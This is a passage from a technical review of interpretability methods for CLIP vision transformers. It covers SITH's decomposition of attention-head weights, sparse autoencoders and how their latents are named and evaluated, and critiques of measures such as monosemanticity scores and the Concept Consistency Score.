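Each part has a reading direction $u_i$, a writing direction $v_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The head measures how much of $u_i$ the token contains, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and writes that amount of $v_i$. In ViT-L/14 each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 parts, so the last four layers have 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 writing directions to name. Each part has its own strength, so one can also edit the model by changing a single $\sigma_i$.

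The writing directions of a head are always at right angles to each other, but the vectors for its concepts can be at other angles. If a head writes "red" and "orange" with equal strength and their vectors are 60° apart, the decomposition returns one direction halfway between them and another along their difference, neither of which is "red" or "orange". A singular vector may therefore mix several concepts, even though it is a natural direction mathematically.

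To name a direction, SITH passes it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection, then centres it as SpLiCE does with image vectors. Gentile and colleagues take the average image vector for this step from a large set of captioned photos, so naming the directions uses images even though finding them does not. Centring makes less sense here than in SpLiCE. A photo's vector contains the average image vector, so subtracting it isolates what is particular to the photo. But a singular vector is only a direction, and subtracting the average shifts all 4,096 of them the same way.

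### How COMP picks concepts

SITH describes each direction as a weighted sum of concepts from ConceptNet 5.5, a database with 1.35 million entries. Ranking the concepts by similarity to the direction would give near-synonyms, while ordinary matching pursuit often picks concepts that have little to do with each other. As a compromise, SITH uses Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), which changes orthogonal matching pursuit in two ways. It allows no negative weights, and after the first pick it gives each candidate a bonus for resembling the concepts already chosen.

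For a candidate concept $\gamma_i$, a remainder $\rho$ and a set $S$ of concepts already chosen, the score is

$$\text{score}(\gamma_i) = \langle \rho, \gamma_i\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\langle\gamma_i,\gamma_j\rangle.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary matching pursuit with non-negative weights. In the invented example below, COMP has already picked "red", and $\lambda$ is 0.3.

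| Candidate | Dot product with the remainder | Similarity to "red" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| "teapot" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Ordinary matching pursuit would pick "teapot" because it accounts for more of the remainder, whereas COMP picks "scarlet", which makes the list easier to read. But if the direction really does combine redness with teapots, COMP's list leaves out the teapots.

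The lists below are for four directions in ViT-L/14, using $\lambda = 0.3$ and five concepts.

| Head | Direction, by strength | Some of its concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8 | Strongest | "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | Strongest | "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Fourth | "ocean beach", "surf culture", "catalina island" |
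| Layer 20, head 4 | Strongest | "two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" |

SITH finds directions within a head that show finer detail than a single label per head. TextSpan had linked head 11 in layer 21 with places, and SITH finds a direction in it for Californian beaches. TextSpan had matched head 4 in layer 20 with texts about people and numbers of subjects, and the head's strongest direction seems to be about pairs, whether of people or credit cards. Gentile and colleagues also found heads for colours and places in CLIP models of other sizes.

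Other entries match only the colour word. One direction for blue includes "blue films", and one for yellow includes "yellow fever". Because COMP chooses from more than a million candidates and gives a bonus for similarity, it can fill a list with phrases that contain the right word but have nothing to do with the colour.

Some parts of a head have reading and writing labels that are opposites or near-opposites. In the colour head in layer 23, one part reads yellow and writes blue, and another reads orange and writes purple. The strongest part of a place head in layer 22 reads rooms in a house and writes outdoor locations. In the smaller ViT-B/32, the strongest part of a colour head reads shades of white and writes black. Gentile and colleagues treat such pairs as evidence that reading and writing share a theme. The labels do share a theme, but the opposites mean that these heads don't simply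 copy a property from a patch to the class token. Perhaps the heads counteract something the token already contains. The reading labels may also be less reliable, because the final projection fits reading directions less well.

### Fidelity, coherence and matching images

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity by the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from concepts. To measure coherence, they had the language model GPT-5-mini rate lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear theme). Ranking by similarity gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which longer lists barely improved. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well but gave less coherent lists. COMP offered the best balance of fidelity and coherence in all four layers, and both measures improved towards the last layer.

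The coherence ratings are weak evidence that the directions themselves are coherent, because COMP selects concepts for their similarity to each other. A direction with two meanings could get a high rating if COMP described only one of them. Checking for this requires measuring fidelity, and even 50 concepts didn't reconstruct every direction perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions also carry information that doesn't correspond to any concept.

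Fidelity also depends on the pool. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than TextSpan's sentences, SpLiCE's vocabulary or the dictionary WordNet, whichever algorithm selected the entries. But ConceptNet has 1.35 million entries, an obvious advantage over a pool of 3,498, so the result doesn't show that its concepts are closer to the model's own.

Gentile and colleagues replaced all the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, and zero-shot accuracy hardly changed on several datasets. They compared the result with the intact model and with one whose heads in that layer output zero. A comparison with randomly chosen concepts would have been more useful, because the other layers were intact and could have accounted for much of the accuracy.

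They also checked the names against photos. For each direction, they found the images whose class token at that layer was most similar to it, and a vision-language model rated from 0 to 2 how well four of these images matched the concepts. SITH scored consistently high, especially in the last layer. TextSpan scored lower, both with its own sentences and with ConceptNet.

The comparison supports SITH's claim to finer descriptions, but the test was lenient. The judge was told to "be imaginative" and to accept symbolic links, and two matching images out of four could earn full marks. The class token also contains information from every earlier part of the network, so the test can show that a direction is associated with beaches, but not that this head added the beach information.

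### What fine-tuning changes

Because SITH works on weights, it can compare a model before and after further training. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on datasets of flowers, pets and birds, updating only the value and output matrices in the last four layers. They used both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which restricts the update to a low-rank matrix. They compared each head's old and new writing directions using the ResiDual team's similarity measure, ignoring signs.

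The directions stayed very similar in every case. To see what had changed, Gentile and colleagues subtracted the old matrix from the new one, decomposed the difference and named its directions with COMP. Most of the resulting lists fitted the new task. They included "alpine flowers" after training on flowers, "english bulldog" after training on pets and "black catbird" after training on birds.

They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing directions and learns few entirely new features. The similarity measure supports only part of this. It gives most weight to the strongest directions. If a head had two directions with strengths of 3 and 1, and training completely replaced the weaker one, the score would still be 0.99. The score stays at 1 if the strengths change but keep their order, so it can't show whether reweighting took place. The evidence fits the simpler description that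 training made small changes to a few matrices and left their main directions in place.

The names of the changes are suggestive, but a list for flowers passed if just one of its five concepts related to flowers or, more generally, nature. The "majority" is hard to interpret without knowing how often lists for random directions would pass. The individual examples are more convincing, since a random update would be unlikely to yield "alpine flowers" as a top concept.

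### What weights leave out

The weights show what a head can write, but what it does write for a photo also depends on attention and on the tokens. If the head gives token $x_k$ an attention weight of $a_k$, the amount of direction $v_i$ that it writes is

$$\sigma_i \sum_k a_k \langle x_k, u_i\rangle.$$

Suppose a head has a "red" direction with a strength of 3 and a "striped" direction with a strength of 1. In a photo of a zebra, the weighted sum might be 0.1 along the reading direction paired with "red" and 0.8 along the one paired with "striped". The head then writes 0.3 of "red" (3 × 0.1) and 0.8 of "striped" (1 × 0.8). SITH would list "red" first, although "striped" matters more for this photo. If the head's attention never selected red patches, the "red" direction could have little effect on the head's output for any photo.

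The two kinds of description agree exactly in the special case where the attention-weighted tokens vary equally in every direction. The principal components of a head's outputs are then its writing directions, and their variances are the squares of the strengths $\sigma_i$. Real tokens don't vary this evenly, so the difference between the two sets of directions reflects the tokens the head receives.

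A description based on activations can miss an ability that the chosen images don't trigger, such as a colour head's response to red when the images are all sketches. A description based on weights includes that ability, but may give equal prominence to abilities the model never uses. Gentile and colleagues plan to study the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Those matrices can show which pairs of tokens would attract attention, but images are still needed to find out how often such tokens occur.

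## Sparse autoencoders and how they compare, 2024 to 2026

SpLiCE takes its directions from the text encoder, and SITH calculates them from the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from the model's activations, and researchers try to describe each direction in words only after training. An SAE can therefore find patterns that nobody thought to put in a text pool, and it works on models without a text encoder, such as DINOv2. Researchers first used SAEs to deal with polysemantic neurons in language models, and since 2024 they have trained many on vision transformers.

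### Learning a dictionary from activations

Researchers run a large set of images through the vision transformer, which stays frozen, and record its activations at one point. They might record the final image vector, the class token after a certain layer, or all the patch tokens there. The SAE is a small network that has to rebuild each recorded vector from a few entries of a dictionary. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, describe the common TopK version. For an activation $x$, it computes

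$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad z = \text{TopK}_k(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ gives every latent a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ highest. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is one latent's direction, a vector of length 1. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the weighted sum of the $k$ chosen directions, plus a constant vector $b_d$. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to reduce the average squared error:

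$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x^{(i)} - \hat{x}^{(i)}\rVert^2.$$

A second loss term can reactivate latents that have become inactive. Jacquier and colleagues used 8,192 latents, of which 32, 64 or 128 could be active for each image.

In the invented example below, the activation is (2, 1, 0.5), there are four latents and $k$ is 2. The constants are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

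| Latent | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. The next training step would tilt the directions of latents 1 and 2 slightly towards the missing part, (0, 0, 0.5). Over millions of activations, the directions come to match patterns that recur often.

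Instead of a TopK rule, older SAEs use a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. This shrinks the activations, as SpLiCE's penalty shrinks its weights. An SAE computes its activations with a single matrix multiplication, whereas SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for every image. The SAE is much faster, but it may not find the best activations for a given image.

### Naming a latent

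Naming is easiest when the SAE reconstructs CLIP's final image vector, because its directions are then in the joint space. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, give each latent the word whose text vector is most similar to the latent's direction $d_j$:

$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos\bigl(d_j,\ M_{\text{text}}(v)\bigr).$$

The vocabulary $V$ consisted of the 20,000 most common English words, and most of the naming tests used one of CLIP's convolutional encoders. One latent was named "asleep", and the images that activated it most strongly showed several species sleeping.

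The names can only be as precise as the vocabulary. Two latents were both named "bridges", although their images showed different kinds of bridge. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave each latent the more specific name that fitted it. Removing "bridges" instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds. A wrong name can thus be mistaken for a discovery about the model. A low cosine similarity between a latent and its word gives some warning, since such latents also had less coherent images in a user study.

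This method needs directions that can be compared with CLIP's text embeddings, so it doesn't work directly on earlier layers or on DINOv2. A more general method is to show a latent's top images to a vision-language model and ask what they have in common. Researchers usually pick the five images with the highest average activation over all patches. They either black out the patches where the latent is inactive or mark the active ones with a heatmap. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top images may not be enough to interpret latents whose activity isn't confined to one place in the image.

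Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, name latents without any photos. They work with models that combine a vision transformer with a language model, and proceed as follows:

1. Give the model a plain white image.
2. At the layer where the SAE was trained, add the latent's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength $\alpha$, to every token.
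3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and ask it to describe what it sees.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) forced single latents to a high value in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked LLaVA to name the image in one word. This raised the average CLIP similarity between LLaVA's answer and the images that most activated that latent from 0.211 to 0.263. For comparison, ImageNet photos scored 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones.

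Ferrando and colleagues compared the two kinds of description on SAEs trained on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They also tested a combination, which gives the model the top images while adding the latent's direction. The table reports two measures. The first is overlap: a segmentation model marks the image regions that match the description, and the score is the intersection over union of those regions with the patches where the latent is active. For the second, an image generator produces images from the description, and the score is the probability that such an image activates the latent more than a random photo does, so 0.5 is chance.

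| Description based on | Gemma 3: overlap | Gemma 3: generated images | InternVL3: overlap | InternVL3: generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Both, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Both, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

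Steering alone is clearly worse at predicting what activates a latent, as expected, since it describes the latent's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same gap in language models, and the same advantage from combining the two methods. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the results depend on the latent's direction.

A vague label can score well on the generated-image test. If a latent responds only to poodles, images generated from the label "dog" would still activate it more than most random photos would.

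Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering avoids a bias in the top images, which often show an animal in front of the thing that the latent responds to. For one latent, the description based on top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense branches with dark berries. They examined the 300 latents for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. For InternVL3, 125 descriptions based on heatmaps named an animal where steering had named a background, compared with 19 based on masked images. The count for steering was zero almost by construction, because its own descriptions determined which latents counted as backgrounds. The difference between 125 and 19 suggests that most of the bias comes from letting the model see the whole photo, and that masking is an easy way to reduce it.

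Steering also needs no image collection and only one pass through the model for each latent, and its descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Descriptions based on top images tended to score better when they were similar to those from steering, so agreement between the two methods can help identify reliable descriptions.

A method that produces more accurate descriptions can also describe fewer latents. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied an SAE in the language-model part of LLaVA-NeXT. They gave the describing model each latent's top images, along with a question and answer about each image. CLIP then ranked all the descriptions by how well they fitted each latent's images. The correct description came first for 45% of latents, up from 15% with images alone. But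 from the same 5,000 latents, the new method produced only 470 visual descriptions and 132 that applied to both images and text, compared with 1,391 from images alone. The number ranked first was therefore about 210 with images alone and between 210 and 270 with the new method, depending on whether the 132 are counted. Most of the improvement may come from leaving out the difficult latents, and ranking first is also easier with fewer competing descriptions.

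### Are latents cleaner than neurons?

An SAE is supposed to produce latents that each respond to one thing. Pach and colleagues measure this with a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a latent resemble each other. They rescale the latent's activations to between 0 and 1, giving $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$, and let another model judge how similar each pair of images is. With $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$, the score is the weighted average

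$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but it couldn't produce the high scores reported for latents that are inactive on most images.

The team trained SAEs on a CLIP ViT-L/14 and used DINOv2 to measure similarity. In each of the five places they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In the last layer's equal-sized SAE, about 90% of latents scored higher than the original neurons.

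The scores of 0.01 and 0.57 exaggerate the difference between the original neurons and the latents. A latent is exactly zero for most images, so those images have no weight in its score. The original neurons take positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an average image still has an intermediate weight. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten photos of dogs and 0.5 on 90 unrelated photos. If pairs of dogs have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0, the neuron scores 0.02. A latent that is active only on the ten dog photos scores 0.8, even though both have the same top ten images. The "neurons" in this comparison are also coordinates of the residual stream or the image vector, and the MLP neurons that earlier methods labelled might score higher.

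The scores of the best latents are weak evidence of a dictionary's overall quality. A latent that responds to only two near-identical photos would score almost 1, and a dictionary 64 times as wide is more likely to contain one. Across all latents, scores rose as the width increased to four times the original, then fell at greater widths.

People's judgements support the score as a measure of how coherent the top images are. Across 1,000 questions, 71 people compared the top 16 images of two units and chose the more focused set. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

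The judging model also affects the score. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP's space but only 0.07 in that of a DINOv3 model. With CLIP as the judge, every latent therefore looks cleaner. Their alternative needs no judge. For each image, it takes the set $B_n$ of active latents, and it scores a latent by the average overlap between these sets for pairs of images that activate it:

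$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

If one photo activates latents for beak, wing, feather and sky, and another activates beak, wing, feather and branch, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between this measure and Pach and colleagues' score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. But the measure is computed from the same latents it evaluates. An SAE with five redundant latents for birds would score well, because those latents would always be active together.

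The most direct evidence comes from a comparison of latents with neurons by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. For each layer, they rated the interpretability of 640 sets of images drawn at random from both kinds of unit, without knowing which kind each set came from. Both they and 16 participants from outside the field found latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The middle layers were hardest to interpret, with latents for things like the narrow space between two objects. In Rao and colleagues' user study, latents also scored higher than raw CLIP neurons named with CLIP-Dissect, both for how coherent the images were and for how well the names fitted.

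Kim and colleagues also tested whether latents are better units for explaining the model's answers. For each image, they kept the units in each layer that mattered most for the correct class and replaced the rest with typical values. They then measured how much of the class's score remained, averaged over selections of different sizes.

| Units kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
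| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

This result shows that a few latents carry much more of what the model uses for a given photo than a few neurons do, and it doesn't depend on people's judgments of the images.

A latent can be coherent without matching a class or an everyday object. In Jacquier and colleagues' SAE for CLIP with 32 active latents, on average only 22% of the images that activated a latent belonged to its most common ImageNet class. A latent for stripes should score low on this measure, since zebras and deckchairs belong to different classes. The average monosemanticity score was 0.50, falling to 0.42 with 128 active latents. They raised the monosemanticity scores by penalising the activations that TopK discards, which discourages latents from being weakly active on images they don't fit. The gain was small for CLIP (0.50 to 0.53) and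 larger for a supervised vision transformer (0.35 to 0.47), with almost no change in reconstruction quality.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same data can end with quite different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by pairing up the directions of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs:

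$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle D_i,\ D'_{\pi(i)}\rangle,$$

where $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, the stability over four runs was 0.54. Fel and colleagues say that, to a first approximation, half the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new. An average of 0.54 could also mean that every direction has a mediocre match, which would be worse, because then no name would carry over reliably.

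Their remedy limits where the directions can be. They first group the training activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix $C$. Every direction must then be close to a weighted average of these centres:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad \text{each row of } W \text{ adds up to } 1, \quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2 \le \delta.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation, which makes the reconstructions more accurate. The idea is that a direction made from real activations can't point somewhere the model never uses. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2. Its last column shows the share of each dictionary's total squared length that lies along its strongest direction, calculated from the stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report.

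| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Share along strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.7% |
| SAE with a penalty instead of TopK | 83.9% | 0.71 | 1.2% |
| Semi-NMF (an older factorisation method) | 67.4% | 0.93 | 19% |
| Convex NMF (an older factorisation method) | 55.5% | 0.93 | 15% |
| Archetypal SAE, relaxed version | 89.3% | 0.93 | 17% |

The archetypal SAE is as stable as the older methods and reconstructs almost as well as the TopK SAE. Some of its stability may simply come from its directions resembling each other, which makes them easier to match between runs. The three most stable dictionaries are also the most concentrated. Initialization may also contribute, because the published pseudocode starts $W$ as an identity matrix, so runs that share cluster centres start from the same dictionary.

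Another test suggests that the constraint also helps latents match individual objects, besides making runs agree. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set of 20 and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per object in the set. On DINOv2, the best latent for each object indicated whether it was present with 94% accuracy for the archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. The TopK result is poor, because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

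### General latents with gaps

A dictionary that reconstructs well can also be misleading, because a latent that seems to represent dogs may not respond to poodles if another latent represents them. Let the direction (1, 0) stand for "dog" and (0, 1) for what distinguishes poodles from other dogs, so that a photo of a poodle gives (1, 1). The SAE can rebuild this vector with two latents, one for each direction, both at a strength of 1. It can also rebuild it with a single poodle latent whose direction, (0.71, 0.71), includes the "dog" part, at a strength of 1.41. Training favors the second solution because it lowers the total activation from 2 to 1.41 and leaves room for another latent under the TopK rule.

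Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They proved that, for a general feature and a more specific one, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own latents. Researchers measure absorption by looking for cases that a concept's main latent misses but other latents cover. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the latent for words starting with S misses three out of ten such words, so its recall is 70%.

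These studies concern language models, and none of the vision studies described above measured absorption. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of data, so vision SAEs probably have the same problem. Absorption matters when removing a concept, because deleting the "dog" latent would not remove poodles. A latent's top images wouldn't reveal this problem, since they don't include images where the latent should have been active but wasn't.

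Matryoshka SAEs should reduce absorption. They order the latents into nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the later ones:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\bigl\lVert x - W_d\, z^{1:m}\bigr\rVert,$$

where $z^{1:m}$ keeps the first $m$ latents and sets the others to zero. Early latents have to cover poodles themselves, because the poodle latent isn't available to the smaller groups. In Pach and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs mostly had higher best scores for monosemanticity than ordinary ones of the same width, but explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance. Absorption may not be the only reason latents go missing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a prompt switched off some of a language model's latents, and that this happened to a broadly similar extent with Matryoshka SAEs.

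### What the reconstruction leaves out

Unlike Gandelsman and colleagues' exact decomposition, an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. In Jacquier and colleagues' tests on CLIP's ViT-L/14, the reconstructions explained 77.5% of the variance in ImageNet vectors with 32 active latents and 87.3% with 128. For SAEs trained and tested on Open Images, a more varied collection, the corresponding figures were 70.0% and 81.0%. The error is larger when fewer latents are used, and Pach and colleagues explained only 31.3% of the variance with a single latent per image.

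The missing part seems to matter little for ordinary classification. Rao and colleagues trained classifiers on the latents of an SAE for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and reached 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a classifier trained on CLIP's own vectors. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, both scored 55.1%. As with SpLiCE, high accuracy doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

An SAE trained on the residual stream also doesn't show which part of the network produced a pattern. A "beach" latent after layer 22 might combine the outputs of a dozen heads. Researchers have instead trained dictionaries on the outputs of single heads to find those that respond to text in images.

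### Learned dictionaries against human concepts

On ImageNet, an untrained SAE covered human-labelled concepts better than a trained one. Rocchi and colleagues also compared trained and untrained SAEs for a vision transformer on CUB, a dataset of bird photos. The trained SAE's activations predicted 81% of the variation in the human concepts, but the untrained SAE's predicted 71%, so predicting concepts from thousands of latents together is not much of an achievement on this dataset. The team also matched each latent with the human concept it correlated with most, then checked whether the 20 most active latents on each photo pointed to the 20 most active concepts. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was only 0.13 for the trained SAE and 0.07 for the untrained one. The latents held most of the information about human concepts, but it was spread over many of them, so few latents could be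 named after a human concept.

Making dictionaries more stable across training runs barely changed how well they matched the concepts people use. The more stable archetypal SAE had an F1 score of 0.130, and the TopK SAE had 0.129.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, treat latents only as "candidate sparse features" for such reasons. They add that patterns that matter to a vision model need not correspond to any word. Fel and colleagues found a latent in DINOv2 for the shadows of dogs, and Kim and colleagues found latents that respond to certain rows or columns of patches whatever the photo shows. People could describe both after looking at the images, but a list of common words or captions probably wouldn't include either description.

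### Five methods side by side

The table compares SAEs with the main methods from earlier years. "Neuron labels" means labels based on what activates a neuron, such as those from MILAN and CLIP-Dissect.

| | Neuron labels | TextSpan | SpLiCE | SITH | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit described | One neuron | One attention head | One image's final vector | One direction in a head's weights | One learned direction at a chosen point in the model |
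| Data and training | Images; MILAN also needs human descriptions for training | Images and a text pool; no training | A vocabulary and average vectors; no training | Weights and a concept list; images only for centring | Many images and a training run for each point in the model |
| Exact or approximate sum | No sum | Heads and other terms add up exactly; texts approximate each head | Approximate | Directions rebuild the weights exactly; concepts approximate each direction | Approximate |
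| Where words enter | After the neuron is chosen | When choosing directions within a head | At the start, as the dictionary | After the directions are found | After training |
| If no word exists | A fixed list gives the nearest word; free text may still describe it | The head gets the nearest sentences | The content is lost or goes to related words | The direction remains, but its list fits badly | The latent remains, with a poor name or none |

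The last row is the best argument for SAEs. When SpLiCE has no word for a concept, its explanation omits the concept or describes it with other words, and the user may not notice. An SAE can learn a latent for the concept, and someone can inspect the images that activate it even if its automatic name is a poor one, such as "prague". But an SAE's dictionary is less dependable, because a standard SAE may learn different latents each time it is trained. SpLiCE always uses the same vector for "dog", and SITH obtains the same directions whenever it analyses the same weights.

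Few of these differences have been measured directly. Latents did better than neurons in the user studies by Rao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. SITH did better than TextSpan in Gentile and colleagues' image ratings, although the test was lenient. Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE with a dictionary learned from images, but that dictionary wasn't a modern SAE, so the result may not hold for modern SAEs.

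No published test seems to compare SAEs with TextSpan or SITH, or all five methods on one model. The accuracy figures in the separate papers aren't comparable, because they come from different CLIP models, and some are for zero-shot classification while others are for classifiers trained on labelled photos. A fair test would use the same model, images and number of directions per image for every method, then compare the reconstructions and the names. It would also need a definition of one unit, since a head in ViT-L/14 has 64 directions and a latent has one.

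## Tests of whether the words fit, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested the texts these methods produce in different ways. Some tested whether the texts can rebuild the vector, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with 60 texts per head. Others tested whether the texts form one coherent idea, as in the language-model ratings of SITH's lists. Neither test establishes that the texts correctly describe what the component does.

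A hypothetical attention head shows how these can differ. It adds one vector to photos of crowds and another, at right angles to the first, to photos taken at night. The crowd vector accounts for 60% of the variance in the head's output and the night vector for 40%.

| Texts | Variance rebuilt | One idea? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "crowd", "audience" | 60% | Yes, crowds | Partly; night is missing |
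| "crowd", "night" | 100% | No | Yes |
| "nightclub", "fireworks" | 100% | Yes, nightlife | No |

The head responds to a crowd at noon and to an empty road at midnight. The vectors for "nightclub" and "fireworks" are two different mixtures of "crowd" and "night", so together they rebuild the head's output perfectly. Because the two words share an obvious theme, someone might wrongly call it the nightlife head. Only checking that label against the head's responses to suitable photos, such as crowds by day or empty places at night, would reveal the mistake.

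### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, introduced a measure of coherence for the attention heads in CLIP's last four layers. It works as follows:

1. Run TextSpan on the head and keep its top five texts.
2. Have ChatGPT write a label for the head from these texts, such as "Locations".
3. Ask GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet separately whether each text fits the label.
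4. Count the texts that all three models accept.

With $T_1, \dots, T_5$ for the texts and $C_h$ for the label, the score is

$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\,[\text{all three judges accept that } T_i \text{ fits } C_h].$$

A score of 5 counts as high, 3 as moderate, and 0 or 1 as low. One "Nature" head scored 5. Its texts included "A meadow", "Flowing water bodies" and "A smoky plume", though the last fits less clearly. A "Material" head scored 3. Its texts included woven fabric and shattered glass, but also "A photo of food".

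The judges compare five texts with a label that another model derived from the same five texts, and they never see an image, so the score can't show whether the head responds to what the label names.

The score also depends heavily on how broad the label is. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, 4 of the 13 high-scoring heads have the label "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would fit almost any text in the pool. Many low-scoring heads have labels such as "Diverse" or "Varied". A head with five unrelated texts could therefore score 5 or 0 depending on which vague word ChatGPT chose.

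A head can also have a clear role without a high score. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, the colour head in layer 22 and the counting head in layer 23, two of the best-known examples from 2023, are missing from the full lists of high-, moderate- and low-scoring heads, so they must have scored 2 or 4.

### Do the model judges agree with people?

To check the language models' judgments, Madasu and colleagues took 100 TextSpan texts from three CLIP models, and one author decided whether each text fitted its label. The author's agreement with the language models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the author and the models each accepted about 70% of the texts, a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on about 92% of them.

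That is good agreement on single texts, but a head's score combines five. If the disagreements were spread at random, the verdicts on all five texts would match for only about two heads in three. The bigger weakness is that the only annotator was one of the study's authors, so there is no measure of how much two people would have differed. The check also covers only whether a text fits a label, which is the easy part of the problem.

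*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, allows a rougher comparison. It checked the texts by hand for the same six models and reported the share of heads with at least three matching texts. The last column below gives the share that meets the same threshold according to the three model judges, calculated from the published distribution of scores.

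| Model and training data | Checked by hand, 2024 | Checked by three models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 15% | 63% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 17% | 77% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56% | 84% |

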